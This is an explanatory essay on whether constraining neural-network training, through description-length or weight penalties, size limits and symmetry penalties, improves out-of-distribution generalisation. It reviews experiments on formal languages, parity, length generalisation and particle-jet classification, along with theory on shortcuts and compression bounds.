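# Does constraining training to reward abstraction make neural networks generalise better beyond their training data?

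## What generalising beyond the training data means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by working through training examples. Generalisation is the network's success on inputs that were not among those examples. The easier form concerns new inputs of the same kind as the training examples. The harder form, out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, concerns inputs from a different source, range or combination of features. Some researchers propose to achieve the harder form by restricting training, either by giving the network less room to store its examples or by making the examples harder to fit, so that it has to learn general rules instead. The evidence on this proposal is mixed and depends largely on how the new inputs differ from the training examples.

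### Training and the training distribution

A network that labels photographs of animals, for example, learns from examples that each pair a photograph x with the right answer y, such as "cat". The network f turns x into a guess f(x), and a loss function ℓ compares the guess with y and returns a number that is larger the worse the guess. At each training step, the computer averages the loss over a batch of examples and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times, and training can end with any setting of the weights that makes the average loss low enough.

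The examples come from somewhere: a website, a hospital, a program that generates sums. The training distribution P is the set of probabilities with which that source yields each possible pair (x, y). Ordinary practice, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it, aims at a low expected loss under P:

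R_P(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

Developers check this on held-out examples, which they set aside at random before training. A network that has merely stored its training photographs does badly on them. The guarantee from passing the check is limited to the network's average performance on further examples from P.

Now let the inputs come from another distribution, Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the new loss as the old one plus a correction:

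R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Classical theory bounds the gap between the loss on the training examples and R_P. It does not bound Δ, the added loss from changing distributions, which is what OOD research studies. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, ranks the cases in levels. The lowest level is new samples from the same population, such as another cat photograph from the same website. Next come samples from new populations, and above them new contexts, where the relation between input and answer has partly changed, as when a network trained on photographs has to recognise the same animals in cartoons.

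### Four kinds of shift

A shift is the particular way in which test data differ from training data. Four kinds matter for what follows.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not after the data shifts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a standard case, in which networks learn to tell blond hair from other hair in celebrity portraits. The portraits include very few blond men, so networks typically learn to use "man" as a sign of "not blond", and they make mistakes once blond men become common.

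Known features can also appear in new combinations. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) generates pictures of circles, rectangles and triangles in four colours and withholds the red circle and the yellow triangle from training. The training set still contains plenty of other red shapes and of circles in other colours.

Test inputs can also be longer or larger than the training inputs. In an example from *The Imitation Game* (2025), a network might train on sums of 10 to 30 digits and be tested on sums of 30 to 50 digits. One test in *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, uses grids at most 15 squares on a side for training and grids of 16 to 20 for testing.

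The last kind is a new domain, where the task stays the same but the data comes from a different source. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* also uses a medical dataset in which the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Slide staining and sample collection can leave traces in the images that help a model make predictions at the first three hospitals but mislead it at the fourth.

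*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes two types of shift between training and test data. In a correlation shift, a feature occurs in both sets but its relation to the answer differs. In a diversity shift, some features occur in only one set. The portraits are an example of the first type, and the fourth hospital is mainly an example of the second. Where a correlation changes, the training set often contains a few counterexamples, such as the blond men in the portraits, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) points out that a learner can exploit them to avoid the misleading feature. A training set of 30-digit sums contains no 50-digit sums that a learner could use in this way.

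A method can therefore help with one shift and harm another. Suppose a change to training makes an animal classifier rely on outline and ignore colour. The classifier will do better when colour stops tracking the label, but worse when a new camera blurs the outlines. Ye and colleagues found that most of the OOD methods they compared could beat ordinary training (minimising only the average loss) on at most one of their two types of shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result from a larger comparison, in which methods that helped under one shift tended to help under others. Both comparisons concern image classification, and neither includes longer inputs. A claim that a constraint "improves generalisation" is hard to assess unless its author names the shift.

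### Why the examples cannot decide

Suppose the whole training set is three points: input 1 with answer 1, input 2 with answer 2, and input 3 with answer 3. Here are four functions that fit it perfectly.

| Function | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 514 |
| the smaller of x and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
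| a stored list, with 0 for any input not on it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is one of an infinite family of functions, x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), that pass through all three points for any number c. We can get any answer at 4 by choosing c. If the source only yields the inputs 1, 2 and 3, all four rows will fit a million further examples equally well and score the same on a held-out test from that source.

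The same thing happens with pictures. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) mentions training on blue circles and red squares and testing on blue squares. If the task is to sort pictures into two classes, sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well on the training pictures but put the blue square in different classes.

Zhao gives the general proof. Let A be a region of inputs that the training source never produces but the new source sometimes does. Suppose two yes-or-no problems have the same right answers everywhere outside A and opposite answers everywhere inside it. Their training data are identical, so a learner that has only those data returns the same function for both. Each of the function's answers inside A is right for one problem and wrong for the other. If a share q of the new inputs falls in A, the function must therefore be wrong on at least a share q/2 of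 the new inputs in one of the two problems. Avoiding this requires an assumption that links A to the rest of the inputs.

So something other than the data has to determine which of the functions that fit the data a network learns. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealised prediction method that favours short programs, concludes that every learning method, including deep networks, must have restrictive inductive assumptions. In practice, which function a network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and the details of the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data, and they show that even a different random seed can change how the network behaves in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes defining underspecification by the number of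 ways to fit the data that produce different predictions on out-of-distribution inputs.

Researchers can make the choice with a hard restriction or a soft preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference using points on a straight line. A hard restriction allows only low-order polynomials, such as straight lines. A soft preference allows polynomials of any order but adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, so the fit uses higher powers only where the data require them. Wilson favours the soft version and thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary, even undesirable, because real data may obey the restriction only approximately. The proposals to constrain training include both kinds.

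D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink helps predict the diagnosis, a network that uses it can score better on the training distribution than one that ignores it. A preference that only breaks ties between networks that score equally well would not rule out using the ink. The constraint would have to be strong enough to make the network give up some accuracy on the training distribution.

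### Abstraction, memorisation and the central argument

An abstraction is a representation that keeps what many cases share and drops the details of each. *Draw Me a Flower* (2021), a study of abstraction in language, adopts a similar definition from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, in which an abstraction keeps shared properties and drops irrelevant distinctions. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, makes relevance depend on the questions asked by defining an abstraction as a small set of summaries that suffices to answer a given set of questions about a system. A physicist who describes a block on a frictionless plane keeps a few numbers and ignores trillions of atoms, which does no harm as long as the questions concern motion that friction hardly affects. The same description is useless for finding the plane's temperature. Similarly, an abstraction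 that answers every training question may have discarded information needed for a test that differs from the training data.

A network memorises when it stores information about individual examples that no general rule would supply. A network that can reproduce a training example has not necessarily memorised it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) consider a language model trained on text that includes the value of 2 to the power 100. The model may produce all 31 digits because it stored them or because it can multiply. Their definition therefore counts only the information a trained model holds about its particular dataset beyond what knowledge of the process that generated the data would provide. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) provides a clear example of memorisation by adding a randomly chosen suffix to every target.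 No rule predicts the suffix, so the network can get it right only by storing it.

The main argument for constrained training is that a learner that cannot store its training examples must find what they have in common. *Too Big to Think* (2025) makes this argument about small language models, which lack the capacity to store their training data verbatim and so, on this view, have to learn its underlying structure.

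There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 99. Each answer lies between 0 and 198 and takes nearly 8 bits to store, so a plain list of answers needs about 76,000 bits. The schoolbook method needs a table of 100 single-digit sums, which takes under 500 bits, plus instructions for carrying. A learner that can store only 5,000 bits cannot hold the list, so if it gets every sum right, it must be using some regularity in the sums. If that regularity is the schoolbook method, the learner can also add 50-digit numbers without learning anything more.

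Both of those ifs are substantial, and the argument needs three assumptions to get past them.

A network can generalise beyond its training data only if a rule connects that data to new cases. Much of what people want from a network follows no such rule. For example, the capital of Australia can't be derived from the capital of France. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training data as a mixture in which a fraction ε of the examples are arbitrary facts and the rest follow a rule. When ε = 1, there is no rule to learn. When ε is between 0 and 1, a network needs capacity to memorise the facts as well as learn the rule, and a constraint that removes this extra capacity stops it from memorising them.

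The learner also has to be able to find the rule. A network too small to store the list may get many sums wrong, since training lowers the loss in small steps and can stop improving long before the network finds any rule. Even a learner that searches perfectly needs the right examples. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study an idealised learner with unlimited computing power that always returns the simplest rule consistent with its data. For rules that a machine with c internal states can carry out on strings of 0s and 1s, they prove that this learner succeeds at every length once it has the answers for all strings up to length 2c − 2. For example, the rule "the string has an odd number of 1s" needs two states, so strings up to length 2 are enough. If the data include only strings up to length 1, the rules "contains a 1" and "ends in 1" fit as well, and they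 also need two states. For a richer class of rules, the context-free grammars, Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives the required length from the complexity of the rule.

The rule must also be the one that still holds after the shift. This assumption is the easiest to overlook, because the argument from storage rules out only long lists. The rule "add the numbers, then subtract 200 if the result is 200 or more" is compact and gets all 10,000 training sums right, but it makes 150 + 150 equal 100. In the portraits, "men are not blond" is also compact. Limited room favours any short description that fits the training data well, and whether that description holds elsewhere depends on the shift.

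### The families of constraint

From here on, "constraint" means anything added to training that limits what a network can store or makes the examples harder to fit. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write one common form as the task loss plus λΩ, where Ω measures how far the network's internal representation departs from some desired property and λ is the weight given to Ω. Some proposed constraints don't fit this formula.

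- Penalties on complexity add a cost for complicated solutions, which researchers measure by the size of the weights or by description length, the number of bits it takes to write down the model plus the data's deviations from its predictions.
- Limits on network size reduce the number of weights and with it the capacity, meaning how much arbitrary information the network can store.
- Long or high-learning-rate training continues well after the network fits its examples, or changes the weights in larger steps, in the expectation that intricate solutions will not last.
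- Bottlenecks make everything pass through a point in the network that lets through only limited information, or only one kind of it.
- Limits on memorisation, mostly for language models, aim to stop a network from storing particular passages while it still learns the patterns they have in common.
- Harder or more varied training changes the examples or the task so that stored answers and easy cues no longer suffice.

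## Penalising complex solutions

The two usual measures of complexity, description length and the size of the weights, can rank two networks in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine which network a complexity penalty favours.

### Counting bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, tells a learner to pick the model H that minimises

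|H| + |D:H|

Here D is the training data, |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and |D:H| is the number of further bits needed to give the data to someone who already has the model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains the sum with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob a model, and then whatever else he needs to recover every answer exactly.

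The second term is the loss that ordinary training already minimises. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability q a codeword of about −log₂ q bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. If the model gives the correct answer to example i a probability qᵢ, the data cost

|D:H| = −(log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ qₙ)

Dividing this by n gives the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for networks that output probabilities. Ordinary training minimises only |D:H|. Adding |H| makes the objective a task loss plus a penalty. Unlike most penalties, this one doesn't need a chosen weight, because both terms are in bits.

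Under MDL, memorising is the better choice when data are scarce. For example, there are 100 sums of two single digits, and each answer is one of 19 numbers, so storing an answer takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, bits. Suppose a rule for addition takes 60 bits. After 10 different sums, a table of answers takes 42.5 bits, so it is the shorter description. The rule becomes shorter after about 14 sums, and once the learner has seen all 100, the table takes 425 bits while the rule still takes 60.

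Now suppose that one of the 100 answers is a typing error. A rule that gives its own answers a probability of 1 gives the wrong entry a probability of 0, so encoding that entry would take infinitely many bits. If the model instead gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 18 numbers, the 99 correct entries take about 1.4 bits in total and the error takes 10.8. With the rule included, the total is roughly 72 bits, still far below 425, so the learner keeps the rule and uses the extra bits to encode the error.

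These results all depend on the rule taking only 60 bits, and that length depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with no built-in addition, the rule might take 600 bits and would never be preferred to the full table, which takes only 425. Theorists try to remove this dependence with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Switching programming languages changes that length by at most a constant, but the constant can be large compared with a small dataset, and no algorithm can compute the length itself. *Solomonoff induction* concludes that any predictor people can run depends on a particular computable way of measuring length.

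With a reasonable description language, MDL settles some cases that limited storage alone does not. It favours plain addition over the wrap-around rule that subtracts 200 from any result of 200 or more, because the extra step takes more bits to state. MDL does not help with the celebrity portraits, because "men are not blond" takes few bits to state and saves bits on almost every picture of a man.

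### Small weights can hold a lot of information

Most developers penalise the size of the weights, which is far easier to compute. For weights w₁ to w_d, the two standard penalties are

L1: λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

L2: λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 shrinks every non-zero weight at the same rate and tends to reduce many of them to zero. L2 shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. With plain gradient descent, L2 is equivalent to weight decay, which removes a small fraction of every weight at each step and can bring about grokking.

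L1 and L2 penalise the size of a weight rather than how much information it holds. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. L1 and L2 both treat 0.02234 as simpler because it is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, while 0.1 is 1/10. The paper encodes a weight as a sign bit plus codes for its numerator and denominator. The code for a whole number has a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. Encoded this way, 1/10 takes 13 bits and 1117/50,000 takes 57.

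Small weights don't rule out memorisation, because in principle one small number can encode a whole dataset. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) show this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* by turning a string of 0s and 1s into the digits after the point in a base-4 number, with a 1 for each 0 and a 3 for each 1. The number lies between 0 and 1 however long the string is, and a network that can read off the digits can recover the whole string. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never reach such weights. In practice they worry about a milder problem, that a network may fit the accidents of its training sample with oddly specific weights.

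The argument depends on high-precision weights, but real hardware stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that weight size and description length then nearly agree. If every weight is a multiple of some step δ and has a fixed maximum, each non-zero weight can be written in a few bits and adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty. A small total penalty therefore means few non-zero weights, so a list of their positions and values is short. Musat also proves the converse, that a short program can be turned into a network with a small penalty, by encoding the program's bits in which weights are zero. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible total penalty grows like K / log₂ K.

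This is a serious reply to the case against L1 and L2, but it has limits. The theorem covers networks that apply the same block repeatedly with a growing memory. It concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, and training may end at weights far from that minimum. The result also holds only as K tends to infinity, whereas the experiments that favour MDL use very small functions.

### Evolving networks with short descriptions

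Those experiments use formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in aaabbb. The networks are recurrent, which means they read one symbol at a time and carry internal values from each step to the next. At each step they predict the next symbol, and they have to count the a's to predict where an aⁿbⁿ string ends.

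In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used artificial evolution to train recurrent networks on the MDL objective. The search started with 125,000 random networks. It repeatedly drew two of them and replaced the one with the larger |H| + |D:H| with a slightly altered copy of the other. Each alteration could add or remove a unit or a connection, or change a weight. |H| covers the whole wiring diagram, including a number of bits for each type of unit. The researchers set these numbers by hand, from 0 bits for a linear unit to 8 bits for a unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1.

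Their clearest result is on binary addition. The networks trained on all pairs of numbers up to 10 (100 sums) or up to 20 (400 sums), and were tested on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers, up to about 250 above the training range. The evolved networks got every digit right in both cases. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, some with L1 or L2 penalties, reached 74.9% after the smaller training set and 79.4% after the larger one. The network evolved on the larger set was small enough to trace by hand, and the researchers proved that it adds any pair of whole numbers correctly.

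That is OOD generalisation to larger inputs, from very little data. On the counting languages the advantage was narrower. After training on 500 strings of aⁿbⁿ, the evolved network made no mistakes on strings up to 1,000 a's longer than any in training, while the best standard network scored 99.8% on the predictable symbols. With only 100 training strings, the evolved networks sometimes did worse. On aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, evolution reached 68.6% and the best standard network 99.8%. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the search, which also failed on Dyck-2, a language of well-matched brackets of two kinds, such as [()]. To process it, a network has to remember which brackets are open and in what order. The researchers built a network by hand that does this. Its total under the objective, where lower is better, was 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the search found.

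*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) points to the small size of the successful networks, some of which have only one or two units between input and output. A large standard network can represent the same rules, and Lan, Chemla and Katzir looked to the training objective to explain why training doesn't find them. They built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, by hand so that it handles aⁿbⁿ for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, the amount of data, the starting weights and other settings. The largest n in the 1,000-string dataset was 21. The best trained network, which had no penalty on its weights, handled every string up to n = 72 and failed at 73 because its counter leaked slightly.

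The two networks have almost identical cross-entropy losses, so their ranking depends on the penalty. With the weakest L2 penalty, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,200, against 42 near the trained one. The correct solution needs large weights to hold the LSTM's internal gates fully open and keep the count exact. Its designers set many of them to 127, and each of these adds more than 16,000 to the sum of squares. Under MDL, the hand-built network scored better, with 3,920 against 5,880. The setup favours MDL, however, since the researchers chose 127 over 128 because it takes fewer bits in their code. They also examined only a two-dimensional slice of the weights around each network, so better or worse solutions may lie elsewhere.

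### The test of Abudy and colleagues

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages. Besides aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-2, they used Dyck-1 (which has one kind of bracket), a language of nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they started with a recurrent network that already gives every next symbol its true probability. They had built some of these networks by hand and taken others from earlier evolutionary runs. They then tested whether training under each penalty would keep the perfect network or move away from it.

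They ran the evolutionary search in two forms. In the first, the search could change both the wiring and the weights, and the starting population contained one copy of the perfect network among random ones. In the second, every network in the starting population was a copy of the perfect one, and the search could change only the weights and biases (constant inputs to the units). The score is the percentage by which a network's loss on the test strings exceeds the lowest loss achievable with full knowledge of the grammar. It can be slightly negative because the test set is finite.

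| Language | MDL, free wiring | L1, free wiring | L2, free wiring | MDL, fixed wiring | L1, fixed wiring | L2, fixed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Nested additions | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
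| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% |

When the search could change the network's wiring, MDL came closest to the optimum on all six languages. On Dyck-2, the L1 and L2 networks overfitted: their loss was more than 5% below the optimum on the training strings and far above it on the test. They had also grown to 1,629 and 2,248 bits, compared with 579 for the perfect network. L1 and L2 do not penalise the number of units, so a search that can add units can easily get round them. Fixing the wiring removes much of the difference. On the easier languages, aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, training stays within 0.2% of the optimum with any of the penalties or with none. MDL keeps a clear lead on Dyck-2 and toy English.

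The 2.0% on Dyck-2 comes from a smaller, imperfect network of 327 bits, which MDL selected even though the perfect network was available. The smaller network's description is 252 bits shorter, and it needs only about 9 extra bits to encode the 500 training strings, so it scores better on the MDL objective. At that rate, the training set would need more than 14,000 strings before the perfect network scored better. As with the single-digit table, the full rule is too long to be justified by the data at hand. A penalty strong enough to stop memorisation can also stop a learner from adopting the full rule.

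For OOD generalisation, the choice of test strings matters more than the size of the gaps. The Dyck-2 test contains every valid string of up to 10 symbols, weighted by its probability under the grammar, but training strings could be up to 200 symbols long, so the test involves no shift to longer strings. The aⁿbⁿ test includes strings with up to 1,000 more a's than the training set, but these are also weighted by probability. Strings with n above 20 have a total probability of about 0.08%, so a network could fail on all of them and its score would hardly change. These results show that MDL recovers the source distribution more exactly, but the evidence that it generalises to longer or larger inputs comes mainly from the 2021 addition experiment.

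The comparison also has weaknesses. Each result comes from one random seed. Some networks assigned zero probability to a correct symbol, which would make their loss infinite, so the researchers replaced the zero with one in ten billion. Both Dyck-2 figures for L1 and L2 with free wiring depend on that correction. The perfect network was in the population from the start, so the experiment tests whether an objective keeps a good solution, not whether a search would find it.

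### An objective that gradient descent cannot follow

All of these networks are tiny, and the main obstacle to larger ones is the search. Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly as a weight changes. In the fraction code, moving a weight from 1/2 to 0.501 increases its code length from 9 bits to 41, and there is no gradient to move it back. Evolution doesn't need gradients, but it is slow. Abudy and colleagues gave each run 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. They also tried gradient descent without MDL, starting from perfect networks for three of the languages, and it moved away from the solution every time. On Dyck-1 the gap started at 0.8%, because this version of the network was slightly imperfect, and rose to 1.0% with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. They tested the penalties at only one strength, λ = 1, so weaker ones might have increased the gap less.

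Shaw and colleagues designed a description length that gradient descent can minimise for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They replace each exact weight with a spread of possible values, and a weight with a wide spread takes fewer bits to describe because its exact value matters less. The number of bits also depends on a shared distribution with several peaks, so a network needs fewer bits when its weights cluster around a few common values. They prove that a version of this objective reaches the best possible compression, up to an additive constant, as the network's size and running time grow.

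They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The OOD test used longer strings than the training data, and guessing would get 50% of them right. Every network fitted its training data perfectly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
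| set by hand | description length | 870 | 100% |

The general solution scores best on the objective, by a factor of more than 3,000 in the bits needed for the weights, but training from random weights never comes close to finding it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers traced part of the problem to the shared distribution, which collapsed to a single peak early on and so lost the clusters that make a description short. They acknowledge that description-length penalties have not yet led to a regulariser that reliably improves generalisation.

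Weight decay doesn't have this problem with gradient descent, and language-model developers use it routinely. But it can still harm performance on OOD inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million weights on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on passages of 4,000 to 8,000. With weight decay, accuracy on the longer passages peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 training steps and then collapsed. Without it, accuracy peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, although accuracy later fell to almost half of that peak.

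The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the length of the training passages. A solution that works only up to 2,000 tokens can still fit the training data, and shrinking the weights evidently doesn't steer the network away from one. Dropout, another regulariser, sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. In the same study, it worked much better under the shift where weight decay had hurt performance, once the researchers had moved it to a different point in the network.

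### Assuming that the simplest fit is the true one

Even if the search problem were solved, and a learner always found the simplest function that fits its data, that function could still be wrong on new inputs. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit argument that it will often be right, in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*.

The first example is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns to draw small pictures of circles that vary in background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small), so three bits describe each kind of picture. The training set has 50,000 pictures of each of the kinds 000, 001, 010 and 100, so no training picture has more than one bit set to 1. When prompted for the other four kinds, 011, 101, 110 and 111, the model draws them correctly, which shows that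 it generalises to new combinations of known features.

To study why, Ge and colleagues use a simpler task. A small network receives a point in three-dimensional space near one of the four training corners and has to return it unchanged. After 400 examples, it also does this near the four corners it has never seen. Many other functions would have fitted the training corners equally well. To compare some of them, the researchers trained more networks on the same task at the training corners but with altered answers at the other four. In 80 trials they gave each of those four corners a random target, in 20 they reassigned them to other corners, and in a last group they blended the right answer with its mirror image. The networks with altered answers had a larger sum of squared weights than the one that generalised.

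The rival networks were built to fail, which limits what the comparison can establish. A network that has to return its input in one region and follow an arbitrary pattern in another has a harder function to represent, so its larger weights are unsurprising. The wrong solutions that matter are those that ordinary training produces, such as a hair classifier that relies on the person's sex, and these may well be simpler than the right one. The task also favours the hypothesis, because returning the input unchanged is about the simplest function possible.

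Ge and colleagues build on this observation by assuming that the true model is the simplest of all the weight settings that minimise the expected loss on the training source. Simplest here means having the smallest R, where R is a measure of complexity such as the sum of squared weights. They also assume that the shift changes only the mix of inputs, not the right answer for any given input. The learner minimises the training loss plus λR, and the theorems bound its excess loss on the new inputs, which is its loss minus the true model's.

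In the easier case, every rival is more complex than the true model by at least a fixed gap Δ. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training examples. One part of the bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes that part four times as large. In the harder case, some rivals are almost as simple as the true model. The proof then requires their weights to be very close to the true ones. If a rival's complexity exceeds the true model's by a small amount s, its weights may differ from the true ones by at most s^τ, with τ at least 9. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)). For τ = 9 that exponent is about 0.93, so ten times as much data cuts the bound to about 12% of its former value, instead of the 10% that a 1/n rate would give.

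These rates are strong for data the learner has never sampled, but they depend on the assumption about R. If a shortcut fitted the source equally well and had a smaller R, the same penalty would favour the shortcut. The theory also assumes that the learner's search finds the best solution, and it covers models with few parameters relative to their data, whereas large networks usually have many.

### What a compression bound guarantees

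A different line of theory needs no assumption that the truth is simple. It proves that a model with a short description will do about as well on new data as on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every model H satisfies

error on P ≤ training error + √((|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where P is the training distribution. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit model can do at most 19 percentage points worse on P than on its training set, and a 60-bit model at most 5.

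The proof is short and assumes that the training examples are random draws from P, so the guarantee covers only error on P. If a model is fixed before seeing any data, its training error estimates its error on P, and the chance that this estimate is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner chooses its model after seeing the data, and might pick one whose training error is low by chance. To cover every model at once, the proof allows each model H a failure probability of δ · 2^(−|H|). These probabilities add up to at most δ for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−|H|) and solving for ε gives the bound.

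Description length affects the bound only through the number of models that could have fitted the training data by luck. Only the polling step links training error to future error, and it works because both sets of data come from P. It doesn't extend to a different distribution Q. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a learner that trains on sequences of up to 16 symbols and is then given one of 100. The longer sequence has probability zero under P, so the model can give any answer to it without changing either side of the inequality. Similarly, the bound correctly implies low error for the wrap-around addition rule on further sums of numbers below 100, but it doesn't cover sums of larger numbers.

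Compression can favour a rule that survives a shift if the training data already contain shifts. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) argues this theoretically, without experiments. When a shortcut fails, the learner needs extra bits to encode the exceptions, as with the mistyped sum. If the data come from many settings and the shortcut fails in some of them, these extra bits add up as settings are added, while the description of a rule that holds everywhere stays the same length. With enough settings, the general rule gives the shorter description. If the shortcut never fails in training, it needs no extra bits, and MDL does not favour replacing it. The outcome also depends on the amount of data, and compression can favour robust features within only a limited range of dataset sizes.

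### A penalty that supplies knowledge

The true rule need not be the simplest function if the penalty contains correct information about that rule. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) is a good example, though Glowacki presents the results as evidence for simplicity. He trained Transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether each one began with a gluon or a W boson. One version minimised only the ordinary classification loss. The other used two copies of each jet, one of them altered by a random Lorentz boost, which is the change an observer moving at a different speed would see. It added to the loss 0.1 times the squared difference between the network's outputs for the two copies.

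The constraint only penalised changes in the network's output under boosts. Both versions had the same 1.26 million weights and the same weight decay. Boosts don't change the laws that govern particles, although detectors make this symmetry approximate in real data. Glowacki therefore encouraged the network to respect a symmetry that still holds when the type of particle changes.

The tests replaced the W bosons with Z bosons, which produce similar jets, and top quarks, which produce very different ones. Neither particle was in the training data. Besides accuracy, Glowacki reports the ROC-AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random jet of the target type than to a random gluon jet. Random guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

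| Test | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, boost penalty | ROC-AUC, ordinary loss | ROC-AUC, boost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W bosons (as in training) | 94.2% | 94.0% | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Z bosons | 76.6% | 78.4% | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| top quarks | 52.6% | 54.1% | 0.418 | 0.532 |

The figures are averages over three runs. For Z bosons, the accuracy gain is 1.8 points, about the same as the spread between runs of the penalised version. For top quarks, the ordinary network ranked jets worse than chance, and the penalised version ranked them slightly better than chance. The penalised version scored higher in both tests, but neither gain is large.

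Glowacki then measured complexity after training. The penalised network's loss was far less sensitive to changes in its weights, and its sharpest curvature was 8% of the ordinary network's. A smaller network could also learn to imitate the penalised network more easily. Glowacki concludes that lower complexity led to better generalisation. The experiment can't distinguish this from the more direct explanation that the network did better on new particles because it had learned a symmetry those particles share. A control with an equally simple network and no symmetry, or with a penalty for a false symmetry, would help distinguish the two explanations.

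## When the simplest solution is a shortcut

Suppose most of the birds in a training set appear against the sky. A network could label a picture "bird" because of the bird's shape or because the picture is mostly blue, and blueness takes far fewer bits to describe. If both predict the label equally well, any penalty on complexity selects blueness. If shape predicts the label slightly better, a weak penalty may leave the network relying on shape, while a stronger one makes it switch to blueness and fail on a bird in a tree.

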